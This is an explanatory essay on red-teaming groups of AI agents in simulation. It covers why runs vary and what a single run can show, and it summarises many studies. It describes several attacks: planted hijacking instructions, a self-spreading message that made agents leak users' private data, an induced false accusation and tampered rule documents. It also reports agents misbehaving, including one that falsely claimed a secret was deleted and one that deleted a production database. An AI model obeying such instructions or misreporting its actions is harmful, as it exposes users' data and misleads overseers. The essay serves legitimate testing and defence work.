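# Simulation-Based Red Teaming of Multi-Agent AI Systems: Running the Tests and Judging Single-Run Results

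## Why groups of agents are tested in simulation, and why runs differ

*Red teaming* a system means deliberately trying to make it fail in order to find its weaknesses. Simulation-based red teaming of multi-agent AI systems does this to groups of AI agents in simulation. An *agent* here is a language model running in a loop with instructions, memory and tools, so that it can act as well as answer. It can place an order or query a database, look at the result, and act again. Agents that affect one another through messages, shared resources or a shared environment form a *multi-agent system*. Testers observe their interaction in a *simulated ecosystem*, an artificial environment with its own rules, tools and population of agents. Researchers have built simulated markets, offices and small towns, including the widely reported Emergence World.

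### Three agents and a double purchase

Suppose a company buys its office chairs through agents. Its buyer agent is instructed to order 100 chairs and to resend the order if the seller does not confirm it within ten minutes. The supplier's seller agent checks the stock and issues one invoice for each order it receives. The company's payment agent pays any invoice that matches an order on file and refuses the rest.

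When tested separately, the buyer agent orders the right chairs and handles a lost message, the seller agent invoices correctly, and the payment agent rejects a forged invoice. If the agents are then connected and a stock check takes twelve minutes, the buyer agent receives no confirmation and repeats the order. The seller agent issues two invoices. Both match an order on file, so the payment agent pays both, and the company ends up with 200 chairs instead of 100. Every agent followed its instructions, but a repeated order looks exactly like a new one, which only matters once the agents are connected.

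Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, give a general reason why tests of single agents carry over poorly to groups. In ordinary software, engineers fix the interface between two components at design time, and a tester can check each component against it. Between agents, the interface is the text one agent generates, as the next agent interprets it. An agent in a group therefore no longer receives the inputs its tester supplied, and its test results come from conditions that the group may never reproduce. This argument does not depend on the paper's military setting.

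Measuring how often the double purchase happens requires defining what counts as repeating the same test. The *configuration* is everything the tester fixes beforehand: models, prompts, roles, tools, permissions, communication links and starting state. A *run* is one complete execution of a configuration from its starting state to its end. The *run-level failure rate* is the share of independent runs of one configuration in which a defined failure occurs. If 12 of 100 independent runs of the chair purchase end in a double purchase, the rate is 12%. Suppose the testers then change one feature of the configuration by giving every order a number. A repeated order carries the same number as the original, so the seller agent can recognise it. In another 100 runs, the testers find one double purchase.

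If that drop holds up, the double purchase is a *structural failure*, meaning that its probability changes when someone changes a feature of the system's arrangement. A *stochastic failure* appears by chance in only some runs of a configuration, and nobody has identified a feature of the arrangement that raises its rate. For example, if the seller agent misreads 100 chairs as 10 in about one run out of several hundred, whatever the testers rearrange, that failure is stochastic as far as anyone knows.

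A failure can be both structural and stochastic. The double purchase is structural, yet it happened in only 12 runs, while 88 runs of the same configuration went fine. The arrangement determined how often the failure occurred, and chance (how long the stock check took, how the seller agent worded its reply) determined which runs failed. The label "stochastic" is also provisional, because it means only that nobody has found a cause in the arrangement, and the next experiment might find one.

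*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026) gives a real but very small example of how the arrangement of agents can affect results. Groups of agents built data-processing pipelines under three arrangements. On plans that needed three or more agents, the arrangement in which each agent saw only a description of the original input passed none of three, while the two that handed on earlier agents' results each passed two of three. Three plans are too few to estimate a pass rate, but the mechanism is easy to follow, since later agents in the first arrangement did not know what earlier agents had done to the data.

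### Where the practice comes from

Social scientists simulated interacting populations long before language models existed. In agent-based modelling, simple simulated individuals follow fixed rules, and the researcher watches what the population does. In the classic example, Thomas Schelling's 1971 segregation model, households with only a mild preference for similar neighbours can end up in sharply divided neighbourhoods. Red teaming, in which an organisation has people attack its own plans or networks, began separately in military exercises and was later used in computer security.

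In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues put 25 language-model agents into a simulated town called Smallville. The agents stored memories and drew on them in later conversations. When the researchers gave one agent the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party, the agents spread the news and some of them came. The study was designed to test believable behaviour rather than safety, but it showed how to build a population of language-model agents with memories and a shared environment.

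Red teaming such a population remains hard. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries set out priorities for AI safety research around a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. In the resulting consensus, they call red teaming a pillar of AI risk assessment, but one that is particularly difficult where several agents interact, because the failures often emerge unexpectedly and are hard to demonstrate in a laboratory. Their example is a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers but may still be unsafe among other self-driving cars. They expect progress to need theory, simulation, adversarial attacks and field tests together. They also note that commercial secrecy can get in the way of jointly testing agents that belong to different companies, a practical obstacle that would arise with the chairs.

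Testing groups of agents in simulation lets the tester plant faults on purpose, and a failed run does no real damage. The tester can also return everything to the starting state and run the test again, but the second result is often different from the first.

### Why one configuration gives different runs

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that a setting called temperature controls this random choice. The same prompt can produce different text when the temperature is above zero. At zero, the model in theory always picks the most likely token.

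In practice, temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output either. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one model produced 80 different answers when it received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

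Runs can differ because computers store numbers to limited precision, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 as 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, but evaluates 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) as 0.1. A server that handles many users groups their requests into batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chips add numbers. An agent's next word can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

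Such errors are tiny and matter only where two candidate tokens are nearly tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show one such case. In one answer, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%; in another answer to the same question, "have" was ahead by 0.01 percentage points. They ran models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. Across these combinations, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a competition mathematics test had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit arithmetic removed the variation on that test. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that the same noise occurs above temperature 0, where it is negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8.

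Researchers disagree on the mechanism. Yuan and colleagues also point to parallel threads on the chip, which can add numbers in varying order. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation for ordinary model serving because repeating one multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gave the same result to the last bit. It concludes that the variation comes from changing load. The lab's software, which adds numbers in an order that does not depend on batch size, made all 1,000 Feynman answers identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a later version. Testers can use such software if they run the model themselves, but those who rent a model depend on the provider. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that requests to OpenAI's service with fixed random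 seeds still diverged, though rarely.

Runs can also differ because messages arrive in a different order or at different times. An agent reads the second message it receives in the context of the first. In the chairs example, a difference of two minutes determines whether one order is placed or two. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, name timing among the possible causes of variation but do not measure it separately.

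Runs can also differ because agents use outside sources. An agent that looks up a price or searches the web receives whatever the source returns that day, so part of its input is determined only during the run. Richard and colleagues point out that the agent also chooses what to look up, and may choose differently under the conditions the tester is comparing. Testers can prevent outside sources from adding variation by simulating them. The agents in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) use ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input, so only the model can make runs differ.

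Runs can also differ because a provider has silently changed a hosted model, or the software around it, without changing the model's name. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that even models with published parameters perform differently from one provider to another. Differences in prompt templates and numerical compression could explain this. An agent can also change without any update, through what it has stored in memory, and tests that are repeated only after an announced release will miss that change. Runs spread over several weeks may therefore include two different systems under the same name.

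The size of the combined effect depends heavily on what is measured. Bjarnason and colleagues collected 60,000 runs of single coding agents, repeating a 500-task benchmark ten times for each set-up. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the variation. Scores varied much less in *MemCode* (2026), where six temperature-0 repeats of a 1,540-question memory test stayed within 0.84 points of one another.

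Total scores make runs look more consistent than they are, because a task that flips from pass to fail cancels one that flips the other way. *ReFold* (2026) reports results for seven agent configurations, each run twice on the same 50 tasks at temperature 0. In six of the seven pairs, the total changed by only one to three tasks, although two to seven tasks flipped in each direction. Khurana ran 100 database tasks three times with each of three models, also at temperature 0, and 7 to 22 tasks gave mixed results, depending on the model. Agents' actions can also differ when the verdict does not change. In *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026), clinical agents given the same case placed different medical orders across identical runs but received the same pass or fail verdict.

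The flips in individual task results are the better guide for someone testing a simulated market or town, because the whole simulation is one long task and there are no 1,539 other tasks to average out its variation.

### How one early message changes a whole run

Go back to the chairs, and let two runs differ in a single reply.

1. The seller agent acknowledges the order. Two openings are almost equally likely: "Order confirmed, checking stock" and "Checking stock for your order". A random draw or a rounding error settles which one it sends.
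2. With "Order confirmed" in its context, the buyer agent waits. Without those words it finds no confirmation, and after ten minutes it repeats the order.
3. The repeated order enters the seller agent's memory as a second order, and a second invoice follows.
4. The payment agent pays both invoices.
5. The next morning the buyer agent has desks to buy and no budget left. It opens a dispute with the seller agent, which stores the complaint and answers every later message with it in view.

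By this point, a tester comparing the two transcripts would struggle to tell that they came from the same experiment, even if nothing random happened after step 1.

Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, traced this route in a real system. Five agents, all running the same small open model, discussed three ways of financing national health care for 20 rounds. Each message and each agent's stated preferences went into a transcript that the next agent read. The model always chose the most likely token, and the equipment could replay a discussion exactly. The researchers then slightly changed the model's internal state at a single token. The text changed within the next ten tokens in 604 of 5,120 trials where the two most likely tokens were close, and in none of the 2,560 trials where the most likely token had a clear lead.

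The researchers let 15 of the altered discussions continue to the end. All 15 still differed in wording. In four, a preference or a decision also changed, and three of those ended with a different final decision. Sixteen replays without a nudge reproduced everything. The researchers picked discussions whose text had already changed, so three in 15 can't be used to estimate how often decisions would change in actual use. The test does show that a one-token change can alter a group's decision, though most of these changes affected only the wording.

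In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) tested changes closer to everyday variation than internal nudges are. They wrote 20 versions of each of 12 policy scenarios, changing phrasing or formatting but no facts, and gave them to five-agent committees on a fully repeatable set-up. Exact reruns matched, but the reworded versions drifted apart round by round and often ended in a different recommendation. When the agents judged once, without discussion, their decisions were often less sensitive to these changes, though not in every scenario. Removing all randomness therefore makes a run repeatable but doesn't make it typical, because a slightly different sentence at the start might have led to a different recommendation.

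The same researchers measured how fast runs of the same committee drift apart. Let D(t) be the average distance between the mean preferences of different runs at round t. If D(t) grows roughly like e^(λt), then λ, the slope of log D(t), measures how fast the runs separate. Using commercial hosted models at temperature 0 with identical prompts, they estimated λ in a single scenario at 0.022 for five copies of one model without assigned roles, 0.054 for the same model with roles, and 0.095 for a mixture of models without roles. From round 3 to round 20, those slopes correspond to distances growing about 1.5-fold, 2.5-fold and fivefold. For mixed models with roles, λ was 0.052, so the effects of mixing models and assigning roles do not simply add up.

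Shimao and colleagues also found that λ fell in all four scenarios they tried when they cut the agents' memory from 15 earlier arguments to 3. Run-to-run variation therefore depends partly on how the system is arranged, so a tester who rearranges a system to fix a failure may change how much its runs vary as well as how often they fail.

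## Stating the claim first: what one run can and cannot show

Suppose the chair company's testers connect their three agents, run the purchase once and receive 200 chairs. They could report this result in at least five ways, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | In the chairs example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility: this failure can happen | These agents, connected this way, can buy twice | One run, with a record that shows what happened |
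| Rate: it happens this often | 12% of runs end in a double purchase | Many independent runs of one configuration, and a definition of the failure fixed beforehand |
| Comparison: it is more common in A than in B | Double purchases are more common with supplier A's agent than with supplier B's | Repeated runs of both, with the same tasks, number of tries and way of counting |
| Cause: feature X produces it | Missing order numbers cause the double purchase | Repeated runs with and without X, with everything else unchanged |
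| Deployment: it will happen in real use | The company will pay for double orders next year | A measured rate, and evidence that stock checks, order volumes and human supervision in the simulation resemble the real ones |

A single run can establish only the possibility claim, because one genuine occurrence of a failure shows that its probability is above zero. The other four claims depend on how often the failure occurs, and one run gives a count of either one out of one or zero out of one. The testers could have obtained the same transcript whether the double purchase happens in 12% of runs or in 95%.

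Even the claim that an outcome is possible applies only to the configuration that was run. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six coding agents on a shared project and instructed one of them to win the others over to an ideology. A belief in the supremacy of AI systems took hold among agents running Gemini 3 Flash or DeepSeek V3.2, but not among agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Ideologies also spread much less when the first agent could write to only one other agent, and a short warning in the agents' instructions stopped them almost completely. One run with Gemini 3 Flash could have shown that the belief can spread through that group, but not whether it can spread among agents running GPT-5.4.

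The record of the run also has to be right. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used a team of AI agents to check 253 reported agent incidents against the most detailed sources they could find. They corrected 76 records, and the sources contradicted two more. For example, one headline attributed the deletion of a finished season of a Swedish television show to an AI agent, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed it to human error.

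### Why one working exploit can justify a repair

Security testers often stop at the first success because an attacker chooses the moment and the wording, and can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 392 attempts, in which a 1% chance of success per attempt gives the attacker a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

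The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) saw a milder form of this effect in agent hijacking tests it published in January 2025. In agent hijacking, an attacker plants instructions in an email, file or web page that the agent will read. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the average success rate over five malicious tasks was 57% when testers tried each attack once and 80% when they tried it 25 times.

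Fixing a fault can also be cheaper than measuring how often it causes failures. The chair company can number its orders in an afternoon, whereas 100 test runs cost money, and the fault stays in place while they run. If the harm is irreversible, even a rare failure may be worth fixing.

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, February 2026) is based on the argument that a single counterexample is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, while showing that it is robust takes extensive evidence. Chouldechova and colleagues, who are severe critics of red-teaming statistics, accept this use of red teaming as a type of "existence proof". They criticize people who turn such results into numbers and then compare them.

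Some security programmes nevertheless ask for more than one success. OpenAI (2026) pays outside researchers for reports of safety problems, but accepts reports of agent hijacking only if the behaviour can be reproduced at least half the time. This rule filters out flukes that an engineer could not study. It would also exclude the double purchase, at 12%, and any attack that works one time in ten, even though such an attack is a serious problem if the attacker can retry freely.

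### What a single success leaves open

A single run that produces a failure doesn't show how often that failure occurs. Wang and colleagues rebuilt 96 of the reported incidents offline and ran agents built on five current models in the rebuilt environments. The agents repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, depending on the model. A single rerun of one of these incidents would usually not have reproduced the mistake.

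For the same reason, a single clean run is almost no evidence of safety. The chair agents produce one 88% of the time, and even a system that fails nine times in ten produces one in every ten runs on average. Wang and colleagues calculate that a configuration with no harm in 15 runs could still have a harm rate of about 20% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The same problem applies to ordinary tasks. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a review of a popular open-source framework for personal agents, notes that completing a task once doesn't test whether the agent can repeat it, complete it when it is worded differently, or handle disturbances such as timeouts.

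One run also cannot show that a repair worked. If the testers add order numbers and the next purchase goes through correctly, the repair may not be the reason, because the old configuration got the purchase right in 88 of 100 runs. When there is an attacker, the attacker can respond to the repair. CAISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model. The upgrade helped against known attacks, the strongest of which succeeded 11% of the time, but when red-teamers wrote new attacks for that model, the strongest succeeded 81% of the time.

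Possibility claims also can't be used to rank systems. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running 13 models. Every model failed at least once, so knowing that a model can be hijacked doesn't distinguish it from the other 12. The rates at which attacks succeeded did differ, from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* highlights both findings. Even these rates give only a rough ranking, because participants varied widely in skill, chose which scenarios to attack, and could switch between models, whose names the organisers had hidden.

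A comparison can also go wrong when two rates count different things. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper that reported success rates of 89% for one attack method and 31% for another. The first rate was based on selecting from 392 responses per request, while the second was based on a single response. To measure the effect of retrying alone, they sent 160 plain requests, with no attack added, to a small Llama 2 model. 83% of the requests succeeded at least once in 50 tries at a high temperature. An earlier study, which used a different judging system, had reported 31% for the same requests with one try each.

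For a claim about causes, the tester needs runs in which the suspected cause is absent. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database, the live data behind a working service. The report blamed the fact that the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. Wang and colleagues treat such a report as a claim about a difference between two probabilities:

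τ = Pr(harm | hazard present) − Pr(harm | hazard removed)

In a simulation, the experimenter decides whether the hazard is present. The original incident provides one observation with the hazard and none without it, so Wang and colleagues built two copies of the project that differed only in whether the tests used the production database or a temporary one. Agents wiped the production data in about half of the runs that used the production database and in none of the 15 runs that used the temporary one. This supports the report's explanation for current models, but a reconstruction cannot show what happened inside Replit's own system.

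Claims about deployment need evidence from outside the test, however many runs it includes. The competition's attackers could read the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom have either advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single-turn attack, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen.

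### Microsoft's network of agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a human user and was activated every few minutes. The agents could post in a forum, write to one another, send money and trade in a marketplace. They voted on one another's posts, and agents with low scores lost access to some tools. By the time of the tests, the agents had built up reputations and weeks of conversations.

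In one test, the attacker sent one agent a single message with instructions to disclose its user's private data and pass the instructions on. The message reached all six agents in the group, and each disclosed data and chose the next recipient. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the agents hit limits on how many actions they could take. By then it had used more than 100 language model calls, at the users' expense.

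The six agents were not independent trials, so six out of six does not establish a rate of 100%. The second agent received the message only because the first had forwarded it, and if the first had refused, the rest would not have received it. The whole chain therefore counts as one run when estimating how often such a message spreads. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) also follows an attack that spreads between agents, but it gives results over repeated runs. The attack infected at least one assistant in 78% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

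In another test, the attacker manipulated a reputable agent into posting a false accusation against a third agent. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence. The agent that posted the accusation wrote 108 of the comments, and the other 41 agents averaged fewer than five each. Microsoft says that the attacker prompted a small number of agents to vote and comment but doesn't say how many, so it is unclear how many of the 42 joined in on their own. More than half of the platform's agents did not comment, and they may have ignored the thread or never seen it. The test shows that a false accusation can set off a pile-on larger than the attacker's own effort. The frequency of such pile-ons is unknown because the test covered only one thread about one target.

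The account is less specific about a third attack, in which three agents under the attacker's control vouched for one another to obtain private information. Microsoft reports that "many agents complied" and that a subset resisted, but it doesn't say how many agents the attacker approached. If ten complied, the compliance rate could be ten out of twelve or ten out of sixty.

Microsoft also states that none of the patterns it found can be reproduced by testing agents in isolation. This is true by definition for the spread itself, since a message cannot spread without other agents to receive it. But a tester could check for the disclosure of private data by giving one isolated agent the same message and a simulated recipient, and seeing whether it hands the data over. Microsoft describes no such test, so its evidence does not show how much of the disclosure came from the network and how much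 from agents that would have obeyed such a message anyway.

The tests are still useful. Microsoft recommends limiting how far and how fast messages can travel and recording which agent told what to whom, and a single demonstrated chain is a fair reason to do both. Microsoft also calls for controlled benchmarks to quantify the risks and check whether the defences work.

### Eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos*

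Shapira and colleagues are more explicit, writing that they did not aim to estimate failure rates. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break a small group of agents built with OpenClaw. The six named agents ran on Kimi K2.5 or Claude Opus 4.6 and had email accounts, persistent memory, a shared chat server and the ability to run commands on their own machines. The study describes eleven cases, one of them from after the two weeks, and five other attempts that the agents mostly resisted.

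Several cases clearly show that a failure can happen. One agent refused a direct request for a social security number but disclosed the number when the researcher asked for the whole email containing it. Another agent, under pressure to delete a secret from its mailbox, disabled its own email program and reported that the secret was gone, but the owner could still see the message on the mail provider's website.

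A seemingly endless conversation shows how easily people misread a single event. Two agents appeared to be answering each other without end, and their owner shut one of them down in alarm. It later turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep them writing. The researchers then tried to produce a loop deliberately in four ways. In the first attempt, the agent finished its task sensibly after about three minutes, and in the second, it started two background programs with no stopping condition. The third led to a confused exchange that lasted about six minutes, and the fourth kept two agents talking for about an hour before they stopped on their own. An hour-long loop is therefore possible, but the conversation that prompted the experiment was not one.

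In another case, a researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a set of rules in a document the researcher could still edit, then added harmful instructions to it. The agent refused to follow them roughly half the time. After each refusal the researcher changed the wording, sometimes guided by the agent's stated reasons, and the agent eventually complied in every case. The same record therefore gives a compliance rate of about 50% when counted per request and 100% when counted per persistent attacker. Anyone comparing this agent with another would need to know which rate the other study reports.

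Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not record all their unsuccessful attempts, so the study cannot provide a success rate for its attacks. Several researchers tried to impersonate an agent's owner and failed before one of them succeeded by opening a new private channel, where the agent could not see its earlier suspicions. Another attack, based on fake authority, failed in more than 14 variations against one agent, but Shapira and colleagues warn that other approaches or later models might give other results.

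The paper's claims about deployment are less careful. The abstract places the vulnerabilities in "realistic deployment settings", but the paper also reports that its set-up did not follow OpenClaw's security recommendations. Under those recommendations, the agents are not meant to be used by several people, and strangers should not be able to message them directly. Many owners may ignore this advice too, and the results would matter a good deal to them, but the study has no data on how many do.

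### Why a live platform cannot simply be rerun

A single result from a live platform is hard to check by repeating the test, because the first test changes the system. During Microsoft's tests, the attacks started a discussion among the agents. One agent wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post, and other agents later repeated its language when refusing attacks that had worked before.

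Suppose an attack succeeds on Monday, the manifesto spreads on Tuesday and the same attack fails on Wednesday. A tester who counts one success in two trials and reports a rate of 50% has averaged two different systems. The configuration includes the starting state, and the agents' memories and the forum have changed by Wednesday, so the runs are not independent repeats of one configuration. The formula for k attempts fails as well, because it assumes the same p each time. It would also be hard to evaluate a defence. If Microsoft had installed a new message filter that Tuesday, testers might have credited the filter with the manifesto's effect.

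History can also make later attacks easier, because one attack can leave behind something the next can use. In *Agents of Chaos*, the agent with the planted rules kept a link to them in its memory and, without being asked, shared the link with another agent.

Some effects are hard to classify even with the full logs. One agent warned another that a researcher's requests for file access looked like manipulation, and the second agent, which had been complying, said it would stop. Shapira and colleagues found no lasting entry about this in the second agent's memory files, so it is unclear whether that agent would have responded differently to a repeat of the request. The software also changed during the study. An upgrade on 10 February fixed scheduled tasks that had often failed to run, so the hour-long loop on 8 February and the planted-rules attack on 11 February ran on different versions.

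Testers can avoid history effects by starting every run from a fresh copy. *ClawSafety* (2026), which uses the same OpenClaw framework, runs each of its 120 test cases in a newly created machine with a prepared set of files. It runs every case three times per model, for 2,520 runs in all. For each case it reports the majority outcome, which hides attacks that succeed less often. An attack that works in 30% of runs would count as failed about 78% of the time, because it would have to succeed in at least two of the three trials.

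A fresh copy also lacks the weeks of conversations and the reputations that Microsoft wanted to study. Testers could save the complete state of an established platform, including memories, votes and unread messages, and start many runs from that copy. Those runs would be genuine repeats, but they would all share one history, and the measured rate would apply to platforms with that history.

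## Building the simulated ecosystem and recording what happens

Testers who want many runs from the same starting point need an environment they control. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2025) divides a simulation into four parts: the agents, the environment they observe and act on, the infrastructure that connects them, and the controls on them, such as access limits and monitoring. The guide, from Australia's Gradient Institute, is for organisations that control all the agents in a system. The chair company falls slightly outside that scope because the seller agent belongs to the supplier, so the testers have to ask for a copy or build a stand-in.

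The agents in the simulation are real models with real instructions, so only their environment needs to be artificial. Their behavior depends on everything that has happened to them so far. Reid and colleagues argue that testing prompts one at a time could not cover all these histories, and therefore call simulation the "workhorse" of testing before deployment. But every part of the simulation is simplified, and some simplifications prevent certain failures from appearing in any run.

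### Three ways to supply the environment

The environment determines what happens when an agent acts. For the chair purchase, it holds the stock, orders, invoices and bank balance, along with rules such as how long a stock check takes. If stock checks always take one minute, the double purchase will never happen, however many times the simulation runs.

Testers can write the environment as ordinary software. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for more than 50 services, including Gmail, PayPal and Slack. The simulated services have their own databases, and the agent's tools have the same names, descriptions and formats as the real ones. The same action in the same state always has the same result. Before each test, scripts fill the accounts with data, such as a user's emails, and testers can reset the environment to any saved state. Several copies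 of the environment can run at the same time, which makes repeating tests quicker.

This control takes a lot of work. Building the platform and its 6,682 test tasks took 17 specialists about 16,000 hours over 20 months, plus $120,000 in model fees. A company testing one purchasing process would need far less. Coded environments also respond only in ways their programmers anticipated. If the buyer agent asks for half the chairs now and half in March, a coded seller may return an error where a real one would agree. Chen and colleagues tested attacks on single agents, so their success rates do not describe groups, but testers could use the same design for an environment that several agents share.

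A language model can simulate the environment instead. Reid and colleagues mention a "storyteller" model that generates the consequences of the agents' actions. Such a model needs little programming and can respond to actions nobody planned for. However, it adds its own randomness to every run, and it may lose track of facts that a database would keep, such as how many chairs are left.

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combines these approaches in a benchmark for single agents that work with images. The environment is written in code, but a language model plays the human user and follows a script. An annotator checked 100 of the conversations and found that the simulated user failed in ten. Another model, used to detect these failures, caught four of the ten and wrongly flagged 17 of the other 90. Removing every flagged conversation left the ranking of the tested agents almost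 unchanged.

More successful agents also tended to have better-behaved simulated users, with a correlation of 0.81. Ma and colleagues take this as a sign that the simulation is reliable. It could mean, though, that the simulated user behaves worse when the agent does, in which case the agents did not all face the same environment.

The third option is to connect the agents to live data, such as current prices and real web pages. This exposes them to messy inputs that a simplified environment leaves out. But testers can't reset the web between runs, and an agent with live tools can send a real email or spend real money. Testers can reduce both problems by recording live responses and replaying them in later runs, though this works only if the agents request something that was recorded.

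Live data and longer histories generally make a test more realistic but harder to repeat. Adding detail to a coded environment doesn't guarantee realism. Reid and colleagues warn that a complex simulation can resemble offices in general but be harder to match to a particular office. They recommend testing in stages, starting with simple simulations, then moving to an isolated copy with realistic constraints, a small supervised pilot, and finally full deployment with monitoring. If two stages give conflicting results, the testers should find out why before continuing.

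They also suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate p by a safety factor n to allow for the simulation's flaws. With n = 2, the chair company would plan for a double purchase in 24% of orders instead of 12%. The choice of n is a judgement, and multiplying doesn't help with a failure the simulation never produced, because p is then zero. For the chair company, it would make sense to look for unexpected failures in a loose environment and then code the relevant part to measure them.

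### Agents, roles and incentives

The simulated agents should have the same model, instructions, tools and memory as the agents the company will deploy. According to Reid and colleagues, changing the wording of a prompt or adding a tool effectively creates a different agent. Testing with a cheaper model saves money, but the results then describe a different system. Reid and colleagues also suggest rewording the prompts without changing their meaning, to see whether the group's behaviour changes. If the double purchase disappears when "resend the order" becomes "send the order again", the testers know that the error depends on the phrasing.

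Roles and incentives need the same care. A seller agent has a reason to accept a repeated order without asking if it is told to maximise sales, but a reason to check if it is told to avoid returns. Numerical goals make results easy to score, but they can also make a purchase resemble a game, and Reid and colleagues caution that behaviour in game-like tests may not carry over to other settings.

The mix of models in the simulation also affects the results. Agents built on the same model can misread the same message in the same way, which Reid and colleagues call "monoculture collapse". A simulation that uses one model for every role can reveal this problem, which a test of one agent can't, but it will exaggerate the problem if the real supplier uses a different model.

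### Links, tools, permissions and memory

Testers have to decide who can write to whom, who can read the messages, and whether messages can arrive late or get lost. If the simulated buyer agent can see the seller's order book, it will find its first order there and have no reason to send another. This access makes the simulation easier to build, but it removes the information gap that causes the duplicate order.

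A short list of tools makes runs cheaper and transcripts easier to read, but it hides failures in choosing between tools. Ma and colleagues gave their agents a registry of 511 tools and a search function. Even the three strongest models in this part of the study found only 87–88% of the tools in each task's reference solution. Some tasks can be solved in more than one way, so missing one of these tools is not always a failure. An agent given only the three tools it needs would not have to search for them, so the test could not show whether it can.

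Permissions in the simulation should match those in the deployed system. If the real bank blocks a second payment of the same amount, a simulation without that block overstates the losses. Testers should still log the blocked payments, because they show what the agents would have done without the block.

An agent that starts with an empty memory is easy to reproduce, but short runs that start this way can miss behaviour that develops as agents adapt to one another. The timing of information can also affect performance. In Ma and colleagues' tests, agents' success rate was nearly 20 percentage points lower when all the images came in the first message than when they came gradually. The researchers attribute this to agents having to refer back to the early images after dozens of tool calls. A simulated buyer agent may therefore perform differently if it receives its whole budget policy at the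 start rather than piece by piece.

### Clock, stopping rule and saved states

In a simple simulator, each agent waits for the previous one to finish, so the buyer agent can't act during the stock check and the double purchase can't happen. To make it possible, the environment needs a clock on which the check takes twelve minutes and the buyer agent's timer goes off after ten. If the clock is simulated, those twelve minutes can pass in seconds and the testers control the order of events, which a busy server can change in real time.

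Timers also affect how fast anything can spread. On the live platform that Microsoft Research attacked, agents had to wait 30 minutes between forum posts. A simulation without that delay would let a false accusation spread faster than it could on the platform.

Testers should fix the stopping rule before the run, for example when the goods arrive, after three simulated days or after 500 actions. Otherwise they may stop when something interesting happens. Action limits ended the self-spreading message on Microsoft's platform, so how long it lasted depended as much on the limits as on the message. Runs that reach a limit should be counted separately from clean runs, since a failure might have come at the next step. If testers stop at the first failure, they won't see whether the agents notice the extra chairs and send them back.

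A saved state has to include the database, memories, unread messages, running timers and the simulated time. If the chair testers forget the timers, the buyer agent in the restored copy waits another ten minutes. They can check a coded environment by replaying a recorded list of actions and confirming that the environment ends in the same state.

### What to log

The logs should let someone who did not watch the run work out what happened and why. The following list adapts the kinds of data Reid and colleagues recommend collecting and adds the configuration.

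| Record | Example from the chair purchase |
|---|---|
| State of the environment | Stock, orders, invoices and balance after every action |
| Actions and tool results | Each order or payment, and what the system returned |
| Messages, with sender, recipient and time | The seller agent's confirmation, sent two minutes too late |
| Agents' memory, plans and written reasoning | The repeated order, stored as a new one |
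| Operating data | Model calls, response times and cost |
| Configuration and ending | Model versions, prompts, settings and the reason the run stopped |

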